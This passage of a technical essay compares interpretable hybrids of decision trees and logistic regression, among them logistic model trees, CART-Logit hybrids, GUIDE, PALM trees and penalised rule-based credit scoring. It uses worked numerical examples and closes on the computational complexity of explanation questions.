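LogitBoost then resumes in each new group. It starts from the parent node's formula, probabilities and weights and adds further lines, using only the cases in the group. Nodes keep splitting until they have fewer than 15 cases or no useful split remains. A group with fewer than five cases keeps its parent's formula.

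Cross-validating the number of rounds at every node would be slow, so by default LMT does it once at the root and uses the same number everywhere. *Speeding Up Logistic Model Tree Induction* (Sumner, Frank and Hall, 2005) replaced cross-validation with the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each round to a measure of how badly the formula fits. This change and a shortcut that leaves the cases with the least weight out of each round made training up to 55 times faster. The new criterion also gives each node its own number of rounds, and its penalty counts for more in small groups, which leads to simpler formulas in leaves with few cases.

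Finally, LMT prunes the tree with CART's method. Landwehr and colleagues first tried the pruning rule of M5′ but could not estimate the expected errors reliably. CART penalizes each leaf, which makes sense here because a child's formula always builds on its parent's, so each split makes the model more complex. If the regressions were fitted separately, two short formulas after a split could be simpler than one long formula without it. If pruning removes every split, the model is a single logistic regression.

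LMT treats missing values more crudely than CART. Before growing the tree, it replaces them with the variable's mean or most common value. If a customer's daytime minutes are unknown, LMT assigns the customer to a leaf as if those minutes were average, then applies that leaf's formula. The prediction doesn't show that a value was filled in.

### The probability formula

In the finished tree, each leaf has one linear function F for each class, made up of an intercept and a coefficient for each variable that LogitBoost has picked. With J classes, the probability of class j is

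Pr(class j) = e^(Fⱼ) / (e^(F₁) + e^(F₂) + … + e^(F_J))

With two classes, F₂ = −F₁, so the log-odds of class one are F₁ − F₂ = 2F₁. The coefficients in F₁ are therefore half the size of those in an ordinary logistic regression, and the odds ratio for a coefficient α is e^(2α) instead of e^α.

With three or more classes, a single coefficient is even less informative. Only the difference between two classes' functions can be interpreted directly, as the log-odds of one class against the other. A positive coefficient in Fⱼ doesn't mean that class j becomes more likely as the variable rises, because the functions for other classes may rise faster.

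### Twelve regions or three

Landwehr and colleagues illustrate the method with an artificial data set, "polynomial-noise". Its 500 points are spread evenly over a square in which x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1. A point belongs to class one if x₁² + x₁ + x₂ plus random noise is positive. Without the noise, the border between the classes would be a curve.

C4.5 approximates the curve with steps and divides the square into 12 regions. Five of these contain six points or fewer, which suggests that the tree has fitted some of the noise. LMT needs only two splits and three leaves. The first split is at x₂ = −0.13. The lower part of the square becomes a leaf, and the upper part splits again at x₁ = 0.09. Landwehr and colleagues print a formula for each leaf, including these two:

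- lower leaf (x₂ at most −0.13): F₁ = −0.39 + 5.84x₁ + 4.88x₂;
- upper right leaf (x₂ above −0.13 and x₁ above 0.09): F₁ = 3.54 + 0.31x₁ + 2.62x₂.

In the upper left leaf, x₂ has a coefficient of 5.52, while that of x₁ is much smaller, at 0.93 in absolute size.

Take a point with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.5. It belongs to the lower leaf, where

F₁ = −0.39 + 3.504 − 2.44 = 0.674.

The log-odds are twice F₁, or 1.348, which gives a probability of 0.79 for class one. Mistaking F₁ for the log-odds would give 0.66.

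The tree's two cuts sort every point into exactly one of three groups, each with a formula that a person can work through with a calculator. But in this example, LMT has moved much of the complexity from the tree into the formulas. Its model has two cuts and nine coefficients, or 11 numbers in all, while C4.5's tree has 11 cuts and a class label in each leaf.

The path to a leaf also no longer determines the predicted class. In C4.5's tree, "x₂ is at most −0.13" would start a rule that ends in class one or class two. In LMT's tree it is the whole path, and the leaf contains points with probabilities from almost 0 (in the bottom left corner) to almost 1 (at the right edge, near the cut). Within the leaf, the predicted class changes along the line x₂ = 0.08 − 1.2x₁, which doesn't appear in the drawing of the tree.

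Some leaves still amount to a rule, and a reader can identify them by checking the corners, because a linear formula reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of a rectangular region. In the upper right leaf, F₁ is lowest at the bottom left corner, where it is about 3.23, so the probability of class one is at least 0.998 everywhere in the leaf. The model therefore predicts class one whenever x₂ is above −0.13 and x₁ is above 0.09. The check is no harder with 13 variables, because the sign of each variable's coefficient shows which end of its range to use.

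### Jumps at the cuts

Each leaf has its own formula, and nothing forces two neighbouring formulas to agree at the cut between them. In the polynomial-noise tree, x₂ is in the first split and also in all three formulas. A small rise in x₂ usually changes the probability a little, but a rise across −0.13 replaces the entire formula. For points with x₁ above 0.09, the probabilities on the two sides of the cut are:

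| x₁ | Just below the cut | Just above the cut | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.293 | 0.998 | +7.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.571 | 0.999 | +6.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.978 | 0.999 | +2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9998 | 0.9990 | −1.51 |

The jump comes from the cut and is not in the data, since the true probability changes smoothly across it. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −0.13, the polynomial is −0.02, so the noise determines the class, and both classes are about equally likely. The model's probability of 0.998 is therefore far too high.

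In the last row, raising x₂ across the cut makes class one slightly less likely when x₁ is 0.9, even though the coefficient of x₂ is positive in both leaves. A reader could not learn this from the signs of the coefficients. The hybrid model also has jumps, such as the one at 246.6 daytime minutes, but there the change in log-odds is the same for all customers who move between the same two leaves. In LMT the change depends on the values of the other variables, here x₁.

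Landwehr and colleagues discuss SMOTI, an earlier model tree that also builds up its formulas on the way down the tree. They expect less extreme jumps where some of the coefficients in neighbouring leaves were fitted to the same cases. That is plausible, and LMT's jumps might well be worse if it fitted each leaf from scratch, but the jump from 0.293 to 0.998 shows that sharing the early rounds doesn't remove the problem. For a case close to a cut, it helps to compute the probability with both formulas. If the results differ greatly, the prediction depends on a threshold that a slightly different sample would probably have moved.

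### Effects from all the data and from one leaf

In LMT, a leaf's coefficients are a running total from several regressions, though a reader would naturally take them as the result of one regression on the cases in that leaf. Landwehr and colleagues, in their first paper on the algorithm (2003), describe the formula in a leaf as a committee of regressions "trained on increasingly smaller subsets of the data".

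In a simple diagram from their later paper, the root's formula is a₀ + a₁x₁, and both of its children inherit it. One child adds a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, and the other adds the same two variables with different coefficients. The coefficient of x₁ is the same in both leaves because it was fitted to all the cases, whereas the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ were fitted only to the cases in that leaf. In real trees, LogitBoost can pick x₁ again in a child and change its coefficient, and the leaf then shows only the sum. A coefficient of 2 could be 1.8 from the root plus 0.2 from the leaf, or 0.2 from the root plus 1.8 from the leaf, and these would support very different conclusions about the cases in the leaf.

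This inheritance addresses the concern raised by Steinberg and Cardell. A leaf with 85 customers has too few cases to estimate a dozen coefficients well, but it may have enough to adjust a formula already fitted to 1,687 customers. In *A Novel Split Selection of a Logistic Regression Tree*, Lee and Jun (2023) call the older approach of fitting each node only on its own cases unstable and prone to overfitting, and regard LMT's incremental fitting as the breakthrough in this family of models.

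A leaf's formula can also contain terms that make no sense locally. Suppose LMT built a tree from the churn data, picked the international plan in the root's regression and later split on the plan. Everyone in one of the new groups would have the plan, but their formula would still contain the plan's coefficient from the root. Within that leaf, the coefficient would just be part of the intercept. It would not describe what happens when one of these customers gives up the plan, because that customer would move to another leaf with another formula.

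An analyst can partly separate what the smaller groups added to a leaf's formula by subtracting the root's coefficients from the leaf's. Both sets are available because LMT fits a formula at every node, since pruning may turn any of them into a leaf. The difference may still include a trend that holds for all the data, because LogitBoost stopped early at the root and the next rounds may continue fitting that trend. This is the more likely explanation if every child changes a coefficient in the same direction by a similar amount. Changes in opposite directions point to a real difference between the groups.

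### Opposite signs in different leaves

Because each leaf has its own formula, a variable can raise the risk in one leaf and lower it in another. Sometimes this reversal is correct. In the polynomial-noise data, the effect of a small change in x₁ is proportional to 2x₁ + 1, which is negative when x₁ is below −0.5 and positive when it is above. A tree that splits on x₁ near −0.5 should therefore have x₁ coefficients with opposite signs on the two sides.

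LMT's tree has no such cut. Its upper left leaf runs from x₁ = −1 to 0.09, so it covers both the falling and the rising part of the curve. These nearly cancel out, which is why the coefficient of x₁ is so small there. The true border between the classes still depends on x₁ in this leaf, since it is at x₂ = 0.25 when x₁ is −0.5 and at x₂ = 0 when x₁ is −1 or 0. A reader who looks only at the coefficient might wrongly conclude that x₁ hardly matters.

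Lee and Jun found opposite signs in real data when they used a variant of LMT to predict whether a substance is readily biodegradable. Their data covered 1,055 chemicals and 41 predictors, six of which have opposite signs in two of the tree's nodes. Lee and Jun write that this "clearly explains the different class-separating patterns", but the signs alone can't establish that. When predictors overlap, as measurements of the same molecules often do, a regression can give one of them a negative coefficient merely to offset another. Within each leaf, a coefficient's sign may also change with the choice of other variables, as in Lipton's example of flu vaccination. Telling the two explanations apart would take confidence intervals, or at least a check that the signs stay the same in new samples.

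LMT also calls for caution because it doesn't look for groups in which the variables work differently. It uses C4.5's splitting criterion, which measures only the mix of classes on each side of a split. Lee and Jun show the consequence with four clusters of points at the corners of a square, where class one occupies the bottom left and the top right. A horizontal cut through the middle would solve the problem, because moving right makes class one less likely in the lower half and more likely in the upper half. But both halves have an even mix of classes, so the cut gains nothing under C4.5's criterion. A version of LMT with this criterion instead cut off small groups at the edge of the data and predicted poorly. Lee and Jun's own criterion gives better scores to splits that leave less overlap between the regression scores of the two classes. With this criterion, the tree split the data through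 the middle, and the regressions in the two halves classified 97 and 100 percent of the points correctly.

Landwehr and colleagues also tried a splitting criterion that accounts for the regression. It chooses splits using LogitBoost's current targets, which are a kind of residual, so it separates cases where the formula's estimate is too low from cases where it is too high. They found no significant difference in accuracy or tree size, and rejected the criterion as the default because it made the tree less intelligible. Weka, the software package that includes LMT, still offers it as an option.

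Landwehr and colleagues split on the classes rather than the residuals because a split on the classes can be understood on its own. For example, customers with more than 246.6 daytime minutes churn more often than the rest. A split on the residuals shows that the regression above it underestimates one group and overestimates the other, which is useful only to someone who can see that regression. They did not test with readers whether splitting on the classes makes the tree easier to read, and it makes the leaves less likely to be the groups that need different formulas.

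### Shared slopes and separate slopes

The hybrid CART-Logit model and the logistic model tree look like different inventions, but one is a special case of the other. For two classes, write the log-odds in leaf t as

aₜ + bₜ·x

where aₜ is the intercept and bₜ·x is short for the sum of the leaf's slopes multiplied by the variables. (For LMT, both are twice the numbers in F₁.) With the leaf indicators U, a single formula covers the whole tree:

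log(p/(1−p)) = U₁(a₁ + b₁·x) + U₂(a₂ + b₂·x) + … + Uₘ(aₘ + bₘ·x)

Now suppose that all the leaves have the same slopes b. Exactly one indicator is 1 for any case, so the slopes come out of the brackets:

log(p/(1−p)) = b·x + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₘUₘ

Taking leaf 1 as the reference turns this into the hybrid's equation, with β₀ = a₁ and γₜ = aₜ − a₁. The hybrid is therefore a logistic model tree whose leaves differ only in their intercepts. If all the slopes are zero, the model is an ordinary decision tree, and if the intercepts are also equal, it gives everyone the same probability. If the leaves share both their slopes and their intercept, the model is a plain logistic regression.

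A tree with m leaves and k variables needs (m − 1)k more coefficients when each leaf has its own slopes than when all leaves share them. With eight leaves and 13 variables, the difference is 91, since separate slopes require 112 coefficients, including intercepts, and shared slopes require 21. LMT often needs fewer than 112 because it leaves variables out.

The identity also explains the jumps. When a case crosses a cut from leaf s to leaf t, its log-odds change by

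(aₜ − aₛ) + (bₜ − bₛ)·x

In the hybrid, the second part is zero, so the jump is constant and a small table can list every move. With separate slopes, the jump depends on every variable whose slope differs between the two leaves. In the polynomial-noise tree, the jump at x₂ = −0.13 is 8.45 − 11.06x₁, which is positive when x₁ is below about 0.76 and negative when it is above.

The identity is about the form of the models. On the same data, the two procedures would usually produce different trees and estimates, because CART and C4.5 choose splits differently and LMT stops its regressions early. The identity still shows which model suits which kind of question.

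To explain one customer's prediction with either model, a reader follows one path through the tree and works through one sum. The sum may be shorter in LMT, since its formula contains only the variables picked on the way to the customer's leaf, while Łapczyński's hybrid has 15 linear terms for every customer.

A logistic model tree is more useful than the hybrid to someone who cares about a single group. A telephone company that is designing an offer for heavy users can read the formula for their leaf and ignore the others. In that formula, e^(2α) is a valid odds ratio for any change that keeps the customer in the leaf. The hybrid can't show whether the international plan matters more to heavy users than to customers who often call the service line, because its design forces the odds ratio to be the same for both groups, 3.34.

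The hybrid is easier to use for statements about all customers, because its odds ratio of 0.33 for the voice mail plan applies in every leaf. A logistic model tree could have a different odds ratio in each leaf, and none in leaves where LogitBoost never selected the plan. A variable's absence from a leaf is weak evidence that it has no effect there, because LogitBoost may have selected another variable that carries nearly the same information.

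The hybrid is also better for finding the effect of crossing a threshold, such as making a fourth service call. One table shows this effect for every customer, whereas a logistic model tree requires two complete predictions per customer.

Comparing groups by their intercepts is a mistake in either model. In a logistic model tree, the intercept aₜ is the log-odds of a case whose variables are all zero, and the leaf may contain no such case. The intercept of 3.54 in the upper right leaf is the log-odds at a point with x₁ = 0, but every point in that leaf has x₁ above 0.09. It is better to compare the average predicted probability in each leaf.

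An analyst choosing between the two models can test whether separate slopes for each leaf improve the model. Adding the products of the leaf indicators and the variables to the hybrid turns it into a full logistic model tree, and the gain in log-likelihood measures what the extra slopes contribute. Łapczyński's churn model has four leaves and 15 linear terms, so this would add as many as 45 coefficients. Some of them would be impossible to estimate, such as a separate slope for the international plan in leaf 6, where every customer has the plan. The comparison should use customers whose data were not used to grow the tree. If the shared slopes predict about as well for those customers, the analyst can keep the hybrid, which has dozens fewer coefficients to interpret.

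## Designs that restrict the linear part to keep the model readable

The hybrid CART-Logit model gives all leaves the same slopes, while a logistic model tree gives each leaf its own. Other designs try to keep a combined model readable by restricting its regressions. Some allow only one variable per leaf, or keep the splitting variables out of the regressions. Others share only some of the slopes, fit a very small tree together with the linear terms, or add short rules to a penalised regression. Most of these restrictions simplify one part of the model but enlarge another.

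### One curve in each leaf

If each leaf can use only one variable, its formula is

log(p/(1−p)) = aₜ + bₜXₜ

where Xₜ is the variable chosen for leaf t. A function of one variable can be plotted, so a reader needs no calculator. They follow the splits to a leaf and look up the probability on its curve. Chan and Loh's LOTUS (2004), Zhang and Loh's PLUTO and Loh's GUIDE all offer this option. They fit a separate regression for each candidate variable and keep the one with the lowest deviance, a measure of poor fit equal to −2 times the log-likelihood.

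In *Logistic Regression Tree Analysis*, Loh applied GUIDE to the data on the Minnesota thunderstorm and got a tree with six splits and seven leaves. The first split separates aspen, black spruce, jack pine and red pine from the other five species. Five leaves use local storm intensity as the predictor and two use trunk diameter, so two plots can show all seven curves. The model has 14 coefficients. A single logistic regression chosen by the Akaike criterion has 36, including three-way interactions, and cannot be plotted this way.

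As in LMT, a variable missing from a leaf's model may still have an effect there. For balsam firs, GUIDE splits at a storm intensity of 0.33. The predicted probability depends on intensity below the split, but only on diameter above it. Two firs of the same diameter therefore get the same predicted probability at intensities of 0.4 and 0.9. The model in that leaf could use only one variable, and diameter fitted better than intensity.

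The plots also depend on the algorithm. On the same data, GUIDE produced 7 leaves, LOTUS 10 and MOB 17. MOB, a method by Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik, requires the same variable in every leaf, here storm intensity, so it can represent diameter only through splits. All three trees first split the species in the same way, but Loh found clear differences between their estimated probabilities. The estimates were much closer when he allowed both diameter and intensity in each leaf.

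### Choosing the splitting variable without bias

CART is biased towards variables with many possible splits, which can put the wrong variable at the top of a tree. In the storm data, CART would favour intensity, with 709 distinct values, over diameter, with 87. Loh calls an algorithm unbiased if it gives every variable the same chance of selection when none is related to the outcome. By this definition C4.5 is biased, and LMT uses C4.5's splitting criterion. Chan and Loh describe negligible selection bias as "very important for tree interpretation" on their software page, *LOTUS version 2.3*.

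LOTUS, GUIDE and PLUTO reduce the bias by choosing the variable first and searching for the cut afterwards. PLUTO does this in four steps:

1. Fit the logistic regression for the current group of cases.
2. Divide the cases into intervals of a candidate variable, or into its categories.
3. Compare the observed number of cases of each class in each interval with the number the regression predicts, using χ² = Σ(observed − expected)²/expected.
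4. Repeat this for every candidate and split on the one with the smallest p-value.

The test detects patterns that the regression has failed to explain. Zhang and Loh illustrate its value with two simulated variables, one with a U-shaped effect on the log-odds and one with a straight-line effect. An ordinary chi-squared test, which ignores the regression, gives 16.95 for the first and 25.67 for the second, so a tree that relied on it would split on the variable that a slope already describes well. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds across the four intervals before testing reduces the statistics to about 14 and 2, so only the U-shaped variable still warrants a split.

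For continuous outcomes, GUIDE looks for patterns in the signs of the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the residual is always positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, however good the prediction. GUIDE therefore first replaces the outcome with a probability estimated by a large collection of trees, then checks where the regression falls above or below that estimate. LOTUS instead uses a chi-squared test that allows for a linear trend. Zhang and Loh consider this test less comprehensive than GUIDE's and note that LOTUS crashes when a variable separates the two classes perfectly.

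PLUTO's own tests were slightly biased at first. Zhang and Loh simulated five variables unrelated to the outcome, so an unbiased method would choose each one 20 percent of the time. With several variables in each regression, PLUTO chose the one categorical variable in 24.9 percent of 1,000 runs. They corrected this by shuffling the outcomes in repeated samples and finding the adjustment that made PLUTO choose numerical variables as often as expected by chance. This lowered the categorical variable's share to 19.8 percent.

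### What a single variable leaves out

Even with unbiased variable selection, a tree with one variable per leaf can make unnecessary splits. If two variables have linear effects, the regression can include only one of them. The algorithm then splits on the other to account for its unexplained effect, although a second linear term could capture it.

Zhang and Loh simulated this with the formula

log(p/(1−p)) = 1 − 0.1X₁² + X₂ + X₃

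in which only X₁ has a curved effect, so a good algorithm should split on X₁. These are the shares of 1,000 runs in which PLUTO chose each variable for the split:

| Variable | True effect | One variable per leaf | Several variables per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | curved | 0.005 | 0.936 |
| X₂ | linear | 0.584 | 0.013 |
| X₃ | linear | 0.411 | 0.016 |
| X₄ and X₅ | none | 0.000 | 0.035 |

With one variable per leaf, PLUTO almost never found the curve. A reader would be wrong to interpret the splits on X₂ and X₃ as thresholds or as signs of an interaction.

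Omitting effects from the leaves also makes the tree larger. Zhang and Loh used census records of 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. With one variable per leaf, PLUTO's tree had 38 leaves and took three diagrams to draw. Allowing several variables per leaf reduced it to 21 leaves, and stricter pruning reduced it to 13. The 13-leaf tree has 76 coefficients and 12 splits. If each leaf of the 38-leaf tree has an intercept and a slope, that tree also has 76 coefficients, but it has 37 splits. The restriction made each leaf easier to read but did not reduce the number of coefficients to check.

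Zhang and Loh acknowledge that interpretability falls as the tree gets deeper and that 21 regressions with several variables may be too many to interpret. Loh made the point about depth in 2009 about another large tree. They did not base these judgments on tests with readers.

In the 13-leaf tree, education and capital gains raise the odds of a high income in every leaf that includes them, but age has a negative coefficient in five leaves and a positive one in the other eight. The five leaves with negative coefficients contain only middle-aged and older people, which is consistent with the chance of a high income rising with age and later declining. This is stronger evidence than opposite signs alone, because the reversal matches how the tree splits people by age.

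The restriction also reduces accuracy somewhat. Across 20 data sets, PLUTO misclassified an average of 17.8 percent of cases with one variable per leaf and 16.8 percent with several. A penalised logistic regression with no tree misclassified 17.1 percent. On the census data, however, the 38-leaf tree had a lower error rate (14.5 percent) than the 13-leaf tree (15.1 percent).

Wei-Yin Loh's main argument for one variable per leaf is that coefficients in a large regression are hard to trust. In a conference paper, Loh (2019) illustrates this with data from 15,941 vehicle crash tests with dummies between 1972 and 2004. The outcome is severe head injury. A logistic regression on the 14,730 complete records has 561 coefficients, because variables such as the vehicle's model have hundreds of categories. Vehicle speed is highly significant in this regression but not significant as the only predictor.

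Loh calls this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a variable has a similar effect within each subset of the data but the effect vanishes or reverses when the subsets are combined. It may have happened because the tests were planned so that faster cars tended to hit softer barriers, which can hide the effect of speed in the combined data. In a smaller set of crash tests that Loh analysed later, half of those with deformable barriers had closing speeds above 60 km/h, compared with less than a quarter of those with rigid barriers.

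Loh's tree for the 1972–2004 data splits first on the angle of impact. In the leaves that use speed, the fitted risk of injury rises with speed, as one would expect. But a leaf with one variable is a regression with a single predictor, and the effect of speed had vanished in a model of that kind. The leaf's curve is reliable only if the splits above it have already separated cases that differ in other important ways. A plot makes the curve easy to see but can't show whether the splits have done this.

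### Variables that only split and variables that only fit

Chan and Loh let the analyst assign each variable a role in LOTUS: splitting, entering the regressions, both or neither. PLUTO does the same for numerical variables, while categorical variables can only split. Suppose the analyst gives no variable both roles. With z for the splitting variables and x for the regression variables, the model is

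log(p/(1−p)) = aₜ + bₜ·x

where the leaf t depends only on z. This solves the problem with the published odds ratios in the churn model. Changing a regression variable never moves a case to another leaf, so its odds ratio is valid for a change of any size. Changing a splitting variable may move the case, but it has no linear term that could add a second effect.

A hybrid model for the churn data would be easier to interpret if daytime minutes, service calls and the international plan were used only for splits in the tree. Łapczyński's odds ratio of 2.56 compares leaf 5 with leaf 3 at equal daytime minutes, but customers in those two leaves cannot have equal daytime minutes. Without a linear term for minutes, two customers in those leaves could match on every variable in the linear part, and the difference between the leaf coefficients would then be the whole difference in their log-odds.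 Similarly, the difference between the coefficients of leaves 7 and 6 would give the whole effect of taking the international plan.

Restricting the linear part makes the model cruder. Customers with 247 and 350 daytime minutes would again get the same probability if they were otherwise alike. If a variable can only enter the regressions, the model cannot represent a threshold in it, such as a jump in risk at the fourth service call. The analyst must also choose each variable's role in advance, and a poor choice can hide the pattern the combined model was supposed to find.

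Loh assigned roles for a different reason when he analysed 3,310 crash tests with a dummy in the driver's seat. He used numerical variables with more than 20 percent of their values missing only for splits, because a split can send the missing cases down one branch, whereas a regression needs a number for each case. One such variable, the angle of a cart used in rollover tests, was missing in 991 tests. He also used angles only for splits, because a single split can pick out a sector of the circle, whereas a regression would usually need the sine and cosine of the angle. One leaf contains 67 tests with an impact angle between 284 and 286 degrees, on the driver's side, and Loh takes the narrow range as a sign that the tests were planned that way.

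The two parts of the model still overlap despite these roles. The distance from the rear of the vehicle to the front edge of the left door both defines a leaf and serves as a predictor in that leaf's logistic curve. Within the leaf, the odds of severe injury rise with this distance. Cars that fall below the cut go to another part of the tree, where the curve doesn't apply.

### Sharing only some of the slopes

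Seibold, Hothorn and Zeileis proposed partially additive model trees, known as PALM trees, for cases where an analyst expects only certain effects to differ between groups. The logistic version is

log(p/(1−p)) = aₜ + bₜ·x + c·w

where the slopes b for the variables x can differ between leaves, but the slopes c for the variables w are the same in all of them. If x is empty, this has the same form as the hybrid. If w is empty, it is a logistic model tree. With eight leaves and 13 variables, one of which has its own slope in each leaf, a PALM tree needs 28 coefficients: eight intercepts, eight local slopes and 12 shared ones. The hybrid needs 21 and the full logistic model tree 112.

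The algorithm alternates between two steps until the results settle. It holds the current estimate of the shared effects, c·w, fixed and grows a tree for the rest of the model. Then it keeps the tree and estimates all the coefficients together. It grows each tree with MOB's method, which tests whether a regression's coefficients stay stable across the values of each possible splitting variable and splits where they are least stable. This method therefore looks directly for groups in which variables have different effects, which C4.5's criterion in LMT does not.

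This design suits a question about one effect, such as whether a treatment works better for some patients. Each leaf shows the treatment's effect for one group, and the shared terms adjust for the patients' other characteristics. Seibold and colleagues applied it to a mathematics exam with two versions. After adjusting for general ability, they found a small group of students who were at a disadvantage with one version.

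A reader has far fewer coefficients to compare than in a full logistic model tree, but has to trust the analyst's decision about which effects to share. If a variable's true slope differs between leaves but the model shares it, the estimate is a single compromise value. If a variable with a shared slope can also split the tree, the problem of holding it fixed returns. Seibold and colleagues tested in simulations whether the method finds the right groups and coefficients, but not whether people understand the result.

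### A small tree fitted with the linear terms

The "regression trunk" of Dusseldorp, Conversano and van Os has the same equation as the hybrid CART-Logit model but grows its tree differently. The trunk algorithm starts with the linear terms rather than adding them to a finished tree. It tries each possible split and refits the whole regression to see which split improves it most. It then uses cross-validation to prune the tree, usually to a few leaves, hence the name "trunk". The original method predicts continuous outcomes, and Conversano and Dusseldorp later developed a logistic version.

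The order affects what a split means. CART's cut at 246.6 daytime minutes might partly approximate a steady rise in risk, because the tree has no slopes. In a trunk, the slope for minutes is already in the model, so a cut has to capture an effect that a straight line cannot. When all effects are linear, the trunk should need no splits.

Even so, not every split in a trunk shows an interaction. A first split on minutes adds only a jump at one value of minutes, which may roughly approximate a curved effect. An interaction appears when the splits combine variables. For example, if the trunk splits on minutes and then splits the customers with few minutes on service calls, it can produce an indicator that equals 1 only for customers with few minutes and many calls. The effect of an extra call then depends on the customer's minutes.

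The equation is the same as the hybrid's, so any variable that appears in both the tree and the linear terms needs the same leaf-by-leaf calculation. This calculation is short when the tree is small, since three leaves give only three pairs to compare. The search is slower than CART's because each candidate split requires a new regression. The argument that the trunk is readable is based on its small size, not on experiments with readers.

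### Short rules in a penalised regression

Penalised logistic tree regression, or PLTR, replaces the single tree with many very small ones. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, designed it for predicting which borrowers will default. It grows a tree with one split for each variable and a tree with two splits for each pair of variables. Leaves of these trees become indicators, such as "income at most 30,000" or "income at most 30,000 and age under 25". The log-odds are

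log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + Σαⱼxⱼ + ΣβⱼVⱼ + ΣγⱼₖVⱼₖ

where Vⱼ is the indicator from the tree for variable j and Vⱼₖ is the one from the tree for variables j and k.

There are far too many indicators for an ordinary regression. With one from each tree, 13 variables give 13 single-variable rules and 78 rules for pairs. Adding the 13 linear terms makes 104 terms, and 30 variables would give 495. PLTR therefore chooses the coefficients by maximising

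log-likelihood − λΣwᵢ|θᵢ|

where θ stands for all the coefficients except the intercept, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the weights w make it lighter for terms that look important in a first fit. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and removes many terms altogether.

Dumitrescu and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on four real credit datasets. They found that it predicted default significantly more accurately than logistic regression and was competitive with a random forest, which averages hundreds of trees. They say it preserves the interpretability of logistic regression.

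Each surviving rule adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so a loan officer can tick the rules that apply and add up their coefficients, much as with a points-based scorecard. The number of surviving rules depends on the data and the penalty, and a model with dozens of them is long even if each rule is short. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2020) published the data and code for *Machine Learning or Econometrics for Credit Scoring*, so anyone can count the rules that survive in their models.

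But the rules also overlap, which makes their coefficients hard to interpret one at a time. Every borrower belongs to one leaf of each small tree, so several rules can apply to the same person. Ten overlapping rules can create up to 1,024 combinations, although many will be impossible, whereas ten splits in an ordinary decision tree create 11 leaves. A single rule also doesn't determine the prediction, because "income at most 30,000 and age under 25" may raise the risk while other rules lower it.

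The overlap is greatest for the most important variables. A two-split tree for income and age starts with the best cut on either variable. If income separates defaulters better than any other variable, all the two-split trees that include it start with the same cut as income's own one-split tree. With 13 variables, a change in income that crosses that cut can change up to 13 indicators. The penalty may remove some of them, but when several rules are nearly the same, a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

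Suleri (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, gives a question that a rejected applicant might ask: what would have happened with a 10 percent higher income? Suppose a model has a slope of −0.01 per thousand of income and three rules:

- income at most 30,000: +0.40;
- income at most 30,000 and age under 25: +0.35;
- income at most 30,000 and a loan above 5,000: +0.25.

A 24-year-old who earns 29,000 and wants to borrow 8,000 meets the conditions of all three rules. If their income rose to 31,900, none of the rules would apply, and the log-odds of default would change by −0.029 − 0.40 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −1.029, which multiplies the odds by 0.36. For a 40-year-old who also earns 29,000 but wants to borrow 4,000, only the first rule applies, and the same rise in income multiplies the odds by 0.65. Neither figure appears in the list of coefficients, so answering the applicant's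 question still requires computing two complete predictions, as with the hybrid.

Income has a single coefficient in a plain logistic regression, but in PLTR its weight may be divided among a slope and a dozen rules. Changing a rule that uses both income and age also changes the effect of age. This weakens one of Suleri's arguments for such models, that experts can easily see and adjust the overall weight of each risk factor.

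Suleri compared PLTR with logistic regression and other rule-based models, and proposed a modified PLTR called 2-UPLTR. In simulations, the only interpretable models that consistently and significantly outperformed logistic regression were 2-UPLTR and one version of RuleFit, another method that puts rules into a regression. The original PLTR did not, so its advantage looks less general than the results of Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest. On loans from the American company LendingClub between 2008 and 2019, 2-UPLTR ranked first and significantly outperformed PLTR and logistic regression.

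Unlike the other designers, Suleri also introduces a score for a model's complexity, and recommends 2-UPLTR to banks that want a model no more complex than logistic regression. The score makes the claim about simplicity checkable, but it is calculated from the model, so it doesn't measure whether a credit manager or an applicant can use the model to answer a question correctly.

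## Which questions about a combined model a computer can answer quickly

Suleri's score describes a model's complexity, but it doesn't answer questions such as why the model rejected a loan application. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing models by how much work a computer needs to answer such questions. In their example, a journal uses software to reject papers, and an author asks why. The editor could name the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The editor could also name facts that guaranteed rejection whatever else the paper contained, such as having more than 10 pages in a font below 11 points. Or the editor could give a rate, such as the journal accepting only 1 in 20 papers that cite none of its own articles.

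Barceló and colleagues consider one type of model more interpretable than another on one of these questions if the question falls into a lower class of computational difficulty for the first type.

### Polynomial time, NP-hard and #P-hard

The classes describe how the work grows with the size of the model. If all the variables are yes/no, a computer can answer any of these questions by trying every combination of values. Thirteen variables have 8,192 combinations, but sixty have more than 10¹⁸, which would take 36 years to try at a billion per second. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For example, an algorithm that takes n³ steps for n variables would need only 216,000 steps for 60 variables.

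A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. #P-hard is the equivalent term for problems that involve counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding a single solution is easy.

### Five questions about one customer

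Take three yes/no facts about a telephone customer: heavy daytime use, frequent calls to customer service and an international plan. A small invented tree tests for the plan first:

- no plan: predict churn for heavy users only;
- plan and frequent calls: predict churn;
- plan and few calls: predict churn for heavy users only.

A linear model can make the same eight decisions. It gives two points for heavy use and one each for frequent calls and the plan, and predicts churn for anyone with at least two points.

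Both models predict that a customer with all three features will churn. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study five questions about such a decision:

- Is a given set of facts a sufficient reason, meaning that it fixes the decision whatever the other facts are? Heavy use is, because the models predict churn for every heavy user. The plan alone is not.
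- What is the smallest sufficient reason? Here it is heavy use. The plan and frequent calls together are also sufficient, and neither is superfluous, but that reason contains two facts.
- What is the smallest change that flips the decision? This customer needs two changes, such as lighter use and no plan.
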